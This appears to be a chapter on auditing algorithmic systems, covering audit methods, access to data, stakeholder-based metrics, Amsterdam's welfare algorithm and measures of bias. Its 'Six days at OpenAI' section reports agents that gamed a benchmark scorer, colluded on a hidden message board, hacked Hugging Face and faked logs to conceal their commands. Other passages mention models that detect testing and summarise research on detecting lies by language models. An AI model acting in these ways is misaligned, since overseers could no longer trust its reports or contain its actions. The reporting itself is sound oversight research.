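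In a user survey, the auditor asks a sample of teenagers and adults the same questions about what they have seen and whether they complained, then compares the answers. Memory is unreliable, but a survey can reveal harms that leave no trace on the platform, such as a teenager skipping meals.

Scraping means collecting web pages automatically. The auditor chooses search terms and times, writes a program that saves the results, and has people label a sample of the videos. Comparing their labels shows whether they agree on what counts as extreme dieting.

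The auditor creates pairs of sock-puppet accounts that differ in one detail, such as a stated age of 14 or 30. A script makes both accounts watch the same videos at the same time, and the auditor compares what the platform recommends next. Because recommendations also vary by chance, the auditor needs many pairs, including some with identical accounts to measure this variation.

To crowdsource data, the auditor recruits volunteers who install a browser extension or hand over a copy of their viewing history. After obtaining consent and removing personal details, the auditor compares what different groups saw.

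| Method | Access needed | What it can establish | Main weakness | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Code, ideally with live settings and data | That a mechanism exists | Published code may differ from what runs | Confidentiality terms or trade-secret claims |
| User survey | People who use the system or are subject to it | What people report experiencing | Cannot show that the algorithm was the cause | Low, apart from privacy rules |
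| Scraping | Public pages | What the platform displayed to the program | Misses personalised content | Breach of terms of service, possibly anti-hacking law |
| Sock puppets | Ability to open accounts | That changing one detail changes the output | Scripts don't behave like real people | As for scraping, plus bans on fake accounts |
| Crowdsourced data | Volunteers and their data | What real people saw | Volunteers may be unusual, and groups differ in many ways | Privacy law, threats from the platform |

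The risks of scraping depend on the country and the platform. For example, Democracy Reporting International (2025) notes that YouTube permits scraping under Google's programme for researchers.

Results from different methods can support each other. A sock-puppet audit during the 2024 US presidential election found a right-leaning bias in the default timelines of new accounts on X. Twitter's own earlier study had found that its algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. Neither study showed which part of the system was responsible, which is one reason to read the code.

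### Reading X's code

Few audits inspect source code directly. Of the 176 platform audits that Urman and colleagues reviewed, only one did, and it did not concern a recommender system. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the roughly 615,000 lines of code that X had published as of its September 2025 update.

Reading that much code from start to finish was not realistic, so they worked backwards. They listed the features that X had described as live or new, began at the code that assembles a user's timeline, and followed the links to each feature. They set aside any code that the current product never reaches. For the rest, they traced each signal to its origin and graded how much of it an outsider could inspect:

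| Class | What the release contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The logic and its values | A rule that drops posts older than 48 hours |
| II | The logic, but not the values in use | A reduction for posts by accounts the viewer does not follow |
| III | Only a call to an outside service | Labels that X's language model, Grok, attaches to posts |
| IV | Only a name | A table of "evergreen" posts that get extra routes to viewers |

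The audit found 13 dead ends, where running code depends on something missing from the release. The most serious ones affect the ranking. An unpublished model predicts 15 kinds of engagement, such as likes and replies, and X combines the predictions using weights that it sets elsewhere. All 30 weights in the published code default to zero, so an auditor can see which kinds of engagement X predicts but not how much weight it gives each one.

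These limits make it hard to tell whether paying for X's blue checkmark buys a larger audience. Code from 2023 multiplied paying authors' scores by four for viewers who followed them and by two for other viewers. By 2025 X had removed those boosts or left them in code that no longer ran. But the ranking model still receives the author's checkmark status, and only X knows how much difference it makes. Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking X for the model's scores on matched posts with the checkmark switched on and off.

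Checking which code the product uses prevented a false finding. The release contained 36 references to settings that looked like further dead ends but belonged to old code that the 2025 product no longer used. The audit describes only what X published. Outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the published code, and the audit did not cover the rewritten version that X released in January 2026.

### How much access is enough

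The simplest level is black-box access, in which the auditor submits inputs and sees outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every auditor should have at least this much. It protects trade secrets better than opening the code, works on very different systems, and can be used before launch. The evidence also comes directly from the system's outputs, whereas a suspicious pattern in the training data might never affect a decision. But black-box access can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

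The paper works out what more an auditor needs by treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as "the name on a résumé makes no difference", and asks how surprising the results would be if it were true. Suppose the auditor submits pairs of résumés that differ only in whether the name sounds white, and the tool ranks the two differently in 20 pairs. If names made no difference, the white-sounding name would come out ahead in 15 or more of those pairs only about 2% of the time. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would therefore report a difference after seeing 15 such pairs, while one who accepts only a 1% risk would need at least 16.

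Like a legal presumption, the starting presumption puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. If the law presumed that the tool discriminated, the vendor would have to produce evidence that it did not. Once the parties have agreed on the presumption and the threshold, they can work out what evidence the test needs and whether black-box access is enough to get it.

Other researchers consider black-box access insufficient for a rigorous audit. Sarah Cen, who co-wrote *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, later helped to test the question experimentally. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated auditors with different amounts of three resources: access to the model's internals, data (the number of queries) and computing power. Each simulated auditor was a small neural network called a probe, whose size represented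 computing power.

At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the numerical scores behind the answer. Further levels added the hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between input and answer, starting with the layer closest to the answer.

| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies by language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
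| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Number of queries | From 4 up to 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each classifier | Between 100 and 3,000 for each language model |
| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Measure of success | Mean absolute error | AUROC | AUROC |

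Mean absolute error is the average distance between the estimated gap and the true one, so lower is better. AUROC is the chance that the probe rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The accuracy of fairness-gap estimates depended mainly on data and computing power. The researchers trained the classifiers on artificial data, deliberately making some fairer than others, and tested the probes on 253 classifiers not used in training the probes. Larger probes cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10. More access to the internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

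This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see, though getting enough of them is difficult. If an auditor averaged yes-or-no answers that were evenly split, the estimated gap would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points with 50 queries per group, and about one point with 5,000. The supermarket's auditor might therefore do better to negotiate for more test résumés rather than for the model's weights.

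How well a probe detected manipulated answers depended mainly on its access to the model. The false answers came from inputs chosen to make them look plausible. A probe given only the final prediction scored about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had. On average, adding the raw score raised this by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06 and the first hidden layer by another 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains information that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and making the probe larger than the smallest sizes rarely helped.

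**Detecting lies** also depended mainly on access. The researchers used existing transcripts in which some models had been instructed to deceive. They counted a reply as a lie if the model wrongly answered a question that it otherwise got right. Adding the hidden layer closest to the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, but each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

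The averages hide differences between models. Probes that used only the text of the replies scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Mistral was also the only model where more data could make up for a lack of access to hidden layers. An access rule based on tests of one model could therefore be wrong for another.

Detection also worked less well on kinds of lie that were not in the training data. With full access and the most data, the average score was 0.99 on the kind of lie in the training data but 0.67 on new kinds. When a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing (0.49 and 0.47). Extra training data often made performance on new kinds of lie slightly worse, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to the kind they were trained on.

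The study was a simulation in which the classifiers had five input features, the manipulation was of one kind, and the lies came from a benchmark. The probes were trained on examples with known answers, which a real auditor may not have. Better methods might achieve more with the same resources, so the results don't establish the minimum an auditor needs. However, the study's trade-off charts overstate performance because they show the best of 64 runs on the test data. The ranking of resources for each task is probably more useful than the exact figures.

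### Data access under Article 40

Outside researchers can rarely negotiate for access, so the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives some of them a legal route to it. Article 40 requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to provide data for research on systemic risks, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to minors.

Under Article 40(12), researchers ask the platform directly for data that is already public, such as a searchable library of posts. To qualify, they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request only what they need (European Commission, 2025).

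Article 40(4) covers non-public data, such as personalised recommendation histories and internal documents, according to the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre. Applicants must also be affiliated with a research institution. They apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform is established makes the decision and, if it approves, asks the platform for the data on the applicants' behalf. Ireland's regulator was responsible for 15 of the 25 services covered in September 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

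Results so far have been poor. *Regulating pressing systemic risks* describes 27 requests made in 2024 across all EU member states, which produced no meaningful data. One authority rejected requests that were not in its national language. At the time, the EU had not adopted detailed rules for Article 40(4); it did so in July 2025. In March 2026 Goanta and Iamnitchi described the rejection of their own application in *If at first you don't succeed*. Two months later, the Commission and several coordinators met the platforms to help launch the first requests (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). But by mid-September regulators had not approved any application for non-public data, according to a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller that Bruns reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

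Tracking cited by Bruns shows that X rejected about three-quarters of applications for access to public data, while TikTok approved about three-quarters. Researchers have also encountered inconsistent forms, delays and faulty data.

The slow procedure is a problem for an auditor with a deadline. A more basic problem is that researchers have to request non-public data without knowing exactly what a platform holds. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called them superficial. The 13 dead ends in X's code could help, because each identifies a specific missing item that a researcher might request. The DSA neither mentions source code nor excludes it.

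Article 40 does not help someone investigating the supermarket's tool, because the tool is not a very large platform. *Addressing the regulatory gap* criticises the EU's AI Act for giving researchers and civil society no comparable access, and proposes adding it, at least for high-risk systems. It also recommends extending the DSA's data access to investigative journalists and campaign groups.

### Checking the evidence a company supplies

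Access is of little use if the evidence is incomplete or false. A company that wants a good result could choose favourable records or treat the auditor's queries differently from everyone else's. Honest companies also make mistakes, such as exporting the wrong date range. Some AI models can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result.

There are several ways to check:

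- **Compare with an independent source.** The auditor can submit the same résumé through the official test system and through the public job site. If it comes 180th in one and 60th in the other among the same applicants, somebody needs to explain the difference.
- **Test for missing records.** The auditor takes a random sample from another source, such as the rejection emails of volunteers, and checks that the company's data includes each case.
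- **Rerun recorded decisions.** The same version of a tool with the same inputs should usually give the same result, though language models can vary from one run to the next.
- **Confirm the version.** A digital fingerprint of the software, taken at the start, lets the auditor check later that nobody has replaced it. The auditor still has to establish that the live service uses that version.
- **Ask how the company selected the evidence.** Interviews with several engineers can reveal filters that the documents don't mention.

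The results on manipulated answers are a reason to use more than one of these checks. Probes given only final predictions could not detect the false ones, but they also had no second source to compare them with. A real auditor with black-box access can often find such a source.

### Six days at OpenAI

An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows how agreed limits and checks on evidence work in practice. In July, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents looked for ways to trick the automated scorer. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a hidden message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

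*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms on which OpenAI invited the three outside researchers to investigate. Two worked for the AI evaluator METR, and the third was a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models.

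The agreement limited them to seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and how they collaborated. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, and how far the security breach extended. The report therefore does not cover whether OpenAI had taken adequate precautions.

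OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts the researchers saw were from 7 July onwards. The review period excluded the agents' use of hidden message boards in training since May and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's own report covered a longer period. It was 37 pages long, compared with 91 for the outside analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

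More access improved the findings. On the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, including some they had already seen, from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. The researchers could then correct some errors, such as their belief that "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project when it was the name of an agent.

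To check that the larger set was reasonably complete, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. They found no sign that OpenAI had removed anything. But in about 7% of transcripts, the agents had successfully faked some entries, making it look as though they had run different commands. The researchers found only small, obvious fakes, but could not rule out better ones.

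The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied heavily on AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. The agents made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the investigation. The researchers wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they had noted it. They also admitted that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced decisions about drafting and redaction. A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of a US transport accident investigator.

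The most significant restriction may have been that the researchers could not run the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. For a thorough investigation, METR wants outsiders to be able to run every model involved and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The three researchers could reconstruct much of what the agents had done, but without running the main model they could not test what it would do in a different situation.

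## Turning affected people's interests into metrics

An auditor who has obtained access to a system still has to decide what to measure. The supermarket's auditor could calculate dozens of numbers about the résumé-ranking tool, and most of them would mean nothing to the applicant ranked 180th. One way to choose is to begin with the people affected and work towards the metrics:

1. List everyone the system affects. The supermarket's list would include the applicants, the recruiter and the store managers who will work with the new staff.
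2. Split any group whose members may fare differently. The tool may rank someone with an unbroken career far above someone equally capable who spent five years caring for a parent.
3. Write down each group's interests, such as an equal chance of an interview, privacy or reliable colleagues.
4. Choose metrics that would show whether the system harms those interests.
5. Judge how much each metric matters to each interest.

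Without the fifth step, readers of the audit have to guess which of the bad scores are serious.

### The relevancy matrix

In *The algorithm audit* (2021), Brown, Davidovic and Hasan developed these steps into an audit instrument. The auditor starts with the purpose of the audit and the context of the system, including who uses its outputs and what harm human decision-makers were already causing. The auditor then assesses 13 metrics in five categories.

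| Category | Metric | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Societal bias | Whether the system reproduces an advantage or disadvantage that already exists in society |
| | Statistical bias | Whether its outputs differ systematically from the true values |
| Effectiveness | Accuracy | How often it is right, and whether that matches what the seller promised |
| | Stability and repeatability | Whether a second run or an irrelevant change alters the output |
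| | Efficiency of data use | Whether it uses irrelevant data, or a simpler algorithm would do |
| Transparency | Transparency of architecture | How much stakeholders can learn about its structure |
| | Explainability | Whether anyone can tell why it gave a particular output |
| | Transparency of use | Whether people know that it is in use |
| | Transparency of data use and collection | Whether people know what data it collects and why |
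| Direct impacts | Potential for misuse and abuse | What harm it could do outside its stated purpose |
| | Infringement of legal rights | Whether using it at all violates someone's rights |
| Security and access | Security and access in use | Who can operate it |
| | Data security and access | Who can reach its data and the inferences it draws |

The relevancy matrix connects these metrics to people's interests. Each cell records how much a poor result on one metric could threaten one interest. Brown and colleagues illustrate it with a fictitious AI system that grades student essays. Their example matrix covers two metrics and two of the students' interests.

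| Student's interest | Societal bias | Transparency of data use and collection |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Low | High |
| Non-discrimination | High | Medium |

Biased grades do not expose a student's data, so societal bias has low relevance to privacy. Whether students know what happens to their data and consent to it has high relevance. The "medium" rating reflects the risk that, if the vendor uses students' essays to update the system, existing bias could compound without the students' knowledge. In a full audit, the auditor would justify every cell in writing.

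Each interest receives a pair of values, the metric's score and its relevance. A low score with high relevance indicates a problem. A regulator would look for such pairs only among the interests it has power to protect, while a company managing its own risks would want every such pair explained. Brown and colleagues present the instrument as a sketch and say the scoring rubrics need much more work.

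### How one more stakeholder changes the result

Brown and colleagues allow numerical scores but give no formula for combining them. The example below adds a simple one and uses invented numbers.

Suppose the supermarket's auditor scores three metrics from 1 (poor) to 5 (good) and rates relevance from 0 (none) to 3 (high). The priority of each flaw is (5 − score) × total relevance. The auditor first considers only the supermarket and the vendor, then adds the rejected applicants.

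| | Accuracy | Societal bias | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric score | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Relevance to the supermarket's interest in good staff | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Relevance to the vendor's interest in avoiding lawsuits | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Priority without applicants | 2 × 4 = 8 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Relevance to applicants' interest in correcting mistakes | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Priority with applicants | 2 × 6 = 12 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 4 × 4 = 16 |

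Accuracy ranks first until the applicants join the list, and then explainability does. The tool and its scores are the same in both cases.

The formula has a weakness in that splitting one stakeholder into several raises the totals for its interests. If the auditor lists the supermarket's human resources department and its store managers separately, with the same interest and the same ratings, accuracy rises to 18 and returns to first place. A company could use this to push an unwelcome finding down the ranking. Using only the highest relevance in each column prevents this. With applicants included, explainability then scores 12 and accuracy 6, however many departments the supermarket lists. This is also closer to the method of Brown and colleagues, who look for any pair that combines a low score with high relevance.

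### Can an auditor score metrics separately from interests?

Brown and colleagues say an auditor should ideally score each metric independently of the other metrics and of anyone's interests. This would let different teams work separately and reuse each other's results, and would help expose double-counting. Brown and colleagues make an exception for direct impacts, because nobody can judge whether a system infringes rights without considering whose rights they are.

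Their claim works well for repeatability. The auditor submits the same résumé twice and compares the ranks, and nobody's interests affect the answer.

It works less well for societal bias, because the auditor has to decide which groups to compare. The supermarket's tool might earn a 5 if the auditor compares men and women, but a 2 if the auditor compares people with and without career gaps. Brown and colleagues could reply that the groups come from the auditor's description of the context. But the list of interests comes from the same description, so an auditor who overlooks carers will probably leave them out of both.

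Explainability has a similar problem, since an explanation that satisfies an engineer may be useless to an applicant. The metrics also overlap. For example, assessing how efficiently an algorithm uses data includes asking whether a simpler, more explainable one would do.

As a compromise, auditors could use the list of interests to choose the groups, the audience for explanations and the scoring rubric, then have people who have not seen the relevance ratings do the scoring. This would keep most of the protection against circular reasoning.

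### Two other ways to connect people and metrics

Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, start from values instead of metrics. They arrange eleven values in a circle, where neighbours tend to support each other and opposites tend to conflict. The circle has two axes:

| One end | Opposite end |
|---|---|
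| Conservation: privacy, security, performance | Openness: transparency, explainability |
| Universalism: respect for public interest, fairness, non-discrimination | Individual empowerment: contestability, human control, human agency |

The team assessing a system breaks each value into criteria and then looks for evidence of each one. The evidence can be a number, a practice or a document. For privacy, one criterion is consent, and the evidence is a written declaration. The team then brings in four groups (developers, auditors, experts in the field and the people subject to the decisions) and finds a suitable way to inform each group.

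In one example, a company builds a system to accept or refuse life insurance applications. Applicants want to know why the system refused them, but some methods of explaining a decision compare the applicant with people in the training data and could expose those people's medical records. Developers can examine this conflict with software that shows which changes to an application would have reversed the decision. Applicants need plain answers to questions such as "Why?" and "Why not?"

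Brown and colleagues' 13 metrics leave out some of the eleven values, notably contestability, a person's ability to challenge a decision. For the applicant ranked 180th, contestability could matter more than most of the metrics. But Yurrita and colleagues treat everyone subject to a decision as one group, whereas Brown and colleagues tell auditors to split such groups. Yurrita and colleagues had not yet tested their framework with users.

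O'Neil's *Auditing as policy* (2023), a submission to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is shorter and more practical. O'Neil starts by asking "for whom does this fail?" The auditor lists pairs of stakeholders and harms, turns each pair into one or more measurements, and sets thresholds and a procedure to follow when a result is unacceptable. O'Neil compares the measurements to dials in a cockpit. For a hiring tool that scores candidates and sorts them into three tiers, a gender panel could have dials for average scores, the share of women and men in each tier, and invitations to interview.

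She admits that this works poorly for systems as broad as ChatGPT or Facebook's news feed, which she considers impossible to audit comprehensively. For those systems, she would examine the most serious pairs, such as teenagers and eating disorders, one at a time.

The three approaches handle conflicting interests differently. Brown and colleagues' matrix shows them side by side but has no rule for trading one off against another. Yurrita and colleagues predict where conflicts will occur and leave the people involved to negotiate. O'Neil wants the most important risks dealt with first, and a threshold can settle a dispute by turning a measurement into a pass or fail. But somebody has to decide which risks are important and where to set the threshold. O'Neil recommends that an ethical review board that broadly represents stakeholders draw up the original list.

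### What affected people notice

Inviting affected people into an audit is useful because they can notice problems that experts miss, as audits started by users have shown. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how Twitter users discovered that the site's image-cropping algorithm focused on white faces and cut out Black ones. Users posted test images, built on one another's results and offered counter-evidence. Twitter said it had tested the algorithm for bias before using it, but people used it in ways its testers had not anticipated. In another case, a team spent months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system, but learned after launch that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

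Shen and colleagues also examine small business owners who worked together to check whether Yelp's review filter penalised businesses that did not advertise with it. The researchers chose well-known cases, so their study cannot show how often users raise false alarms.

In a more controlled test, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues held three workshops in which 21 people audited a search engine for Wikipedia articles (*All Eyes on the Ranker*, 2026). For the query "famous doctor", an older keyword method scored 0.09 on a standard measure of relevance and a neural ranking model scored a perfect 1. Participants preferred the neural results but noticed that most of the doctors were men and many were European. They asked how the system defined fame, where its articles came from and how they could report a bad result.

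A relevance score measures none of this, but that is limited evidence against experts, because the workshops had no expert group for comparison and a separate fairness metric might have detected the lack of women. The organisers had also introduced the session with a search for "chemist" that showed too little gender and ethnic diversity, so participants knew what to look for. The participants' requests for information about sources and a way to complain are stronger evidence, because no score for the results would cover them.

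Participants were also slow to notice a deliberate fault. The researchers added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to Helen Keaney's biography, which raised it from 17th place into the top five for the query "Tylenol". Participants accepted the results at first and became suspicious only after several prompts from the organisers to look more closely. Rezk and colleagues attribute this partly to the trust participants had developed in the neural model during earlier tasks.

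A much larger study, *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026), examined which problems the public would want auditors to review first. Language models played people of different races, gender identities and political views, and chose between two actions in everyday situations. The groups' choices differed significantly in 506 cases. The researchers showed 306 of these cases, two at a time, to 500 American adults, who made 8,010 judgments about which case deserved priority for a bias review.

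The size of a disparity was a poor predictor of how much priority people gave it. The correlation was weak for political views (0.26, where 1 is perfect) and close to zero for race (0.04) and gender identity (0.06). The researchers had kept only cases with significant differences, which may have weakened the correlations by removing the smallest gaps. People gave more priority to cases with higher stakes and to those in which every simulated member of a group made the same choice. Participants' comments suggest that the size of the gap mattered little for race because many objected to race influencing the choice at all.

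An auditor who ranks problems by the size of the gap would therefore probably rank them differently from the public. But the public's ranking is not very reliable. When different participants saw the same pair, they agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely better than chance. Some accepted differences that fitted their own stereotypes. One objected to a case in which male characters called caregivers more often than female ones, arguing that women are more attentive to children.

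Majority rankings can also hide a minority's interest. A case in which every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a preprinted one ranked 276th out of 306, although portraying a whole group as identical is a form of stereotyping. Alexander and colleagues recommend keeping dissenting views alongside the ranking and recruiting people from the groups portrayed. Their 500 participants were members of the general public, so the results reflect public priorities more than those of the people harmed.

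### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, software to identify welfare applications that deserved investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, yet they found no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigated. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more real problems. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the software could spare up to 125 people from debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

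The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. City officials chose the fairness measure. They decided that the model should wrongly flag an equal share of each group, because an investigation without cause harms people and they wanted to spread that burden evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows how much this choice mattered. Its figures for the city's original model include four ways to compare Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

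| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group that it flagged wrongly (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flagged people that it flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of people with nothing to investigate that it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

By the third measure, the model looks harsher on Dutch applicants. The city rejected that measure for focusing on the efficiency of the predictions. An honest applicant might have chosen the fourth, the chance that the model flags somebody with nothing to investigate. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants fared about 1.7 times as badly as Dutch ones, compared with 1.3 times on the city's measure. An auditor told to score "societal bias" without considering anyone's interests would have no basis for choosing between these results.

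The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, first saw the plan in autumn 2021. Its feedback persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to exclude age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should discontinue it. The council also called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

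No fairness measure addresses that objection, since a city can distribute wrongful investigations evenly and still conduct too many. Yurrita and colleagues' framework does include whether the technology is desirable at all, as a criterion under respect for public interest. Amsterdam continued, with approval from its data protection officer, a data commission and the consultancy Deloitte.

In a first test without consequences for applicants, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city's caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens. The data scientists then reweighted past cases in the training data by nationality, and the gap between Western and non-Western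 applicants almost disappeared. On the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page, the city said that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the revised model. This time it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. That comparison with caseworkers is uncertain because the two accounts differ on whether they screened the same applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports suggests the threshold for flagging people was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas the old process flagged only about 7% of people receiving benefits. A higher threshold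 could have reduced investigations, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

The model also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants. The city had not measured this gap, and the reweighting to correct for nationality widened it. A better list of affected people would have included parents, especially because an earlier Dutch fraud-scoring system that Amsterdam had used treated parenthood as a risk factor. Lighthouse Reports found the gap by designing tests that the city ran on its own data, so the finding depends on the city having reported the numbers accurately.

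The city ended the pilot in November 2023. It estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Applicants went back to caseworkers, whose decisions the city's analysis had found to be biased. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, told reporters that the council had always said the existing system discriminated. Stopping the software met the council's demand but did not resolve its complaint about the existing system.

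### Objections to participation

Consulting affected people costs money, but the payments to participants are small. Rezk and colleagues paid 21 people £40 each (£840 in total), and Alexander and colleagues paid 500 people $3 each ($1,500 in total). Staff time probably costs more, because someone has to prepare the sessions and analyse the responses. Still, Amsterdam paid Deloitte many times those amounts, and the supermarket could learn a lot by spending an afternoon with ten rejected applicants.

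Critics also question whom the participants represent. The search audit recruited through posters and mailing lists on a university campus, and most participants were under 35. How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants from the participants. One person who has experienced a harm can be enough to reveal it, and the auditor can then measure how common it is. But if the auditor wants relevance ratings, another set of participants might produce a different order, so the auditor should recruit from each affected group and report the groups' ratings separately.

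Some officials doubt that affected people will ever be satisfied. Paul de Koning, who managed the Smart Check pilot, said there was "too much emotion" in the Participation Council for all its members to support the idea. He may have been right about the vote, but the council's argument about proportionality rested on the low rate of fraud and did not depend on emotion.

The most serious objection is that consultation can be a token exercise. Rezk and colleagues cite research finding that commercial priorities drive most stakeholder involvement in practice. In Amsterdam, the council could influence the variables but could not stop the project, and elected city councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. Promising redress may not win people over either. A study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* found that a hypothetical right of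 appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not change their basic opposition.

To fix this, the organisation has to say at the start which decisions participants can change, and whether those include dropping the system. The supermarket, for example, could let applicants' representatives choose one of the metrics. It could also publish their objections with the audit and commit to answering each one in writing before it renews the vendor's contract.

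## Measuring bias

Measures of bias often give conflicting results, as they did for Amsterdam's Smart Check, because each one measures a different kind of unfairness. Several of them usually cannot be equal across groups at once.

### What each measure counts

Most of the measures are calculated from four counts. A tool predicts yes or no for whether each person has a certain property, and the true answer may become known later. True positives (TP) and false positives (FP) are the correct and incorrect yeses, and true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN) are the correct and incorrect noes.

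| Measure | Formula | The complaint it captures | Data the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | People selected ÷ people considered | "Hardly anyone like me gets through" | Everyone's group and decision |
| Impact ratio | Group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate | The same, as a proportion | The same |
| Demographic parity gap | Selection rate of group A − selection rate of group B | The same, in percentage points | The same |
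| False positive rate (FPR) | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | "I would have done nothing wrong, and the tool flagged me" | Group, decision and true outcome, including for people who got a no |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN ÷ (FN + TP) | "I could have done the job, and the tool rejected me" | The same |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | "A yes is less reliable for that group" | Group and true outcome of people who got a yes |
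| Calibration | Share who have the property among people with score *s*, compared between groups at every *s* | "A score of 7 should mean the same for everyone" | Group, score and true outcome |
| Counterfactual test | Decision with marker A − decision with marker B, averaged over matched pairs | "Another name would have got me an interview" | The ability to submit invented cases |

Demographic parity holds if selection rates are equal across groups, and predictive parity holds if positive predictive values are equal. Error rate balance requires both the false positive rate and the false negative rate to be equal across groups. Which of these errors harms the person being assessed depends on what a positive prediction means. A defendant is harmed by a false positive, which wrongly labels them high risk, while a job applicant is harmed by a false negative, which wrongly denies them an interview.

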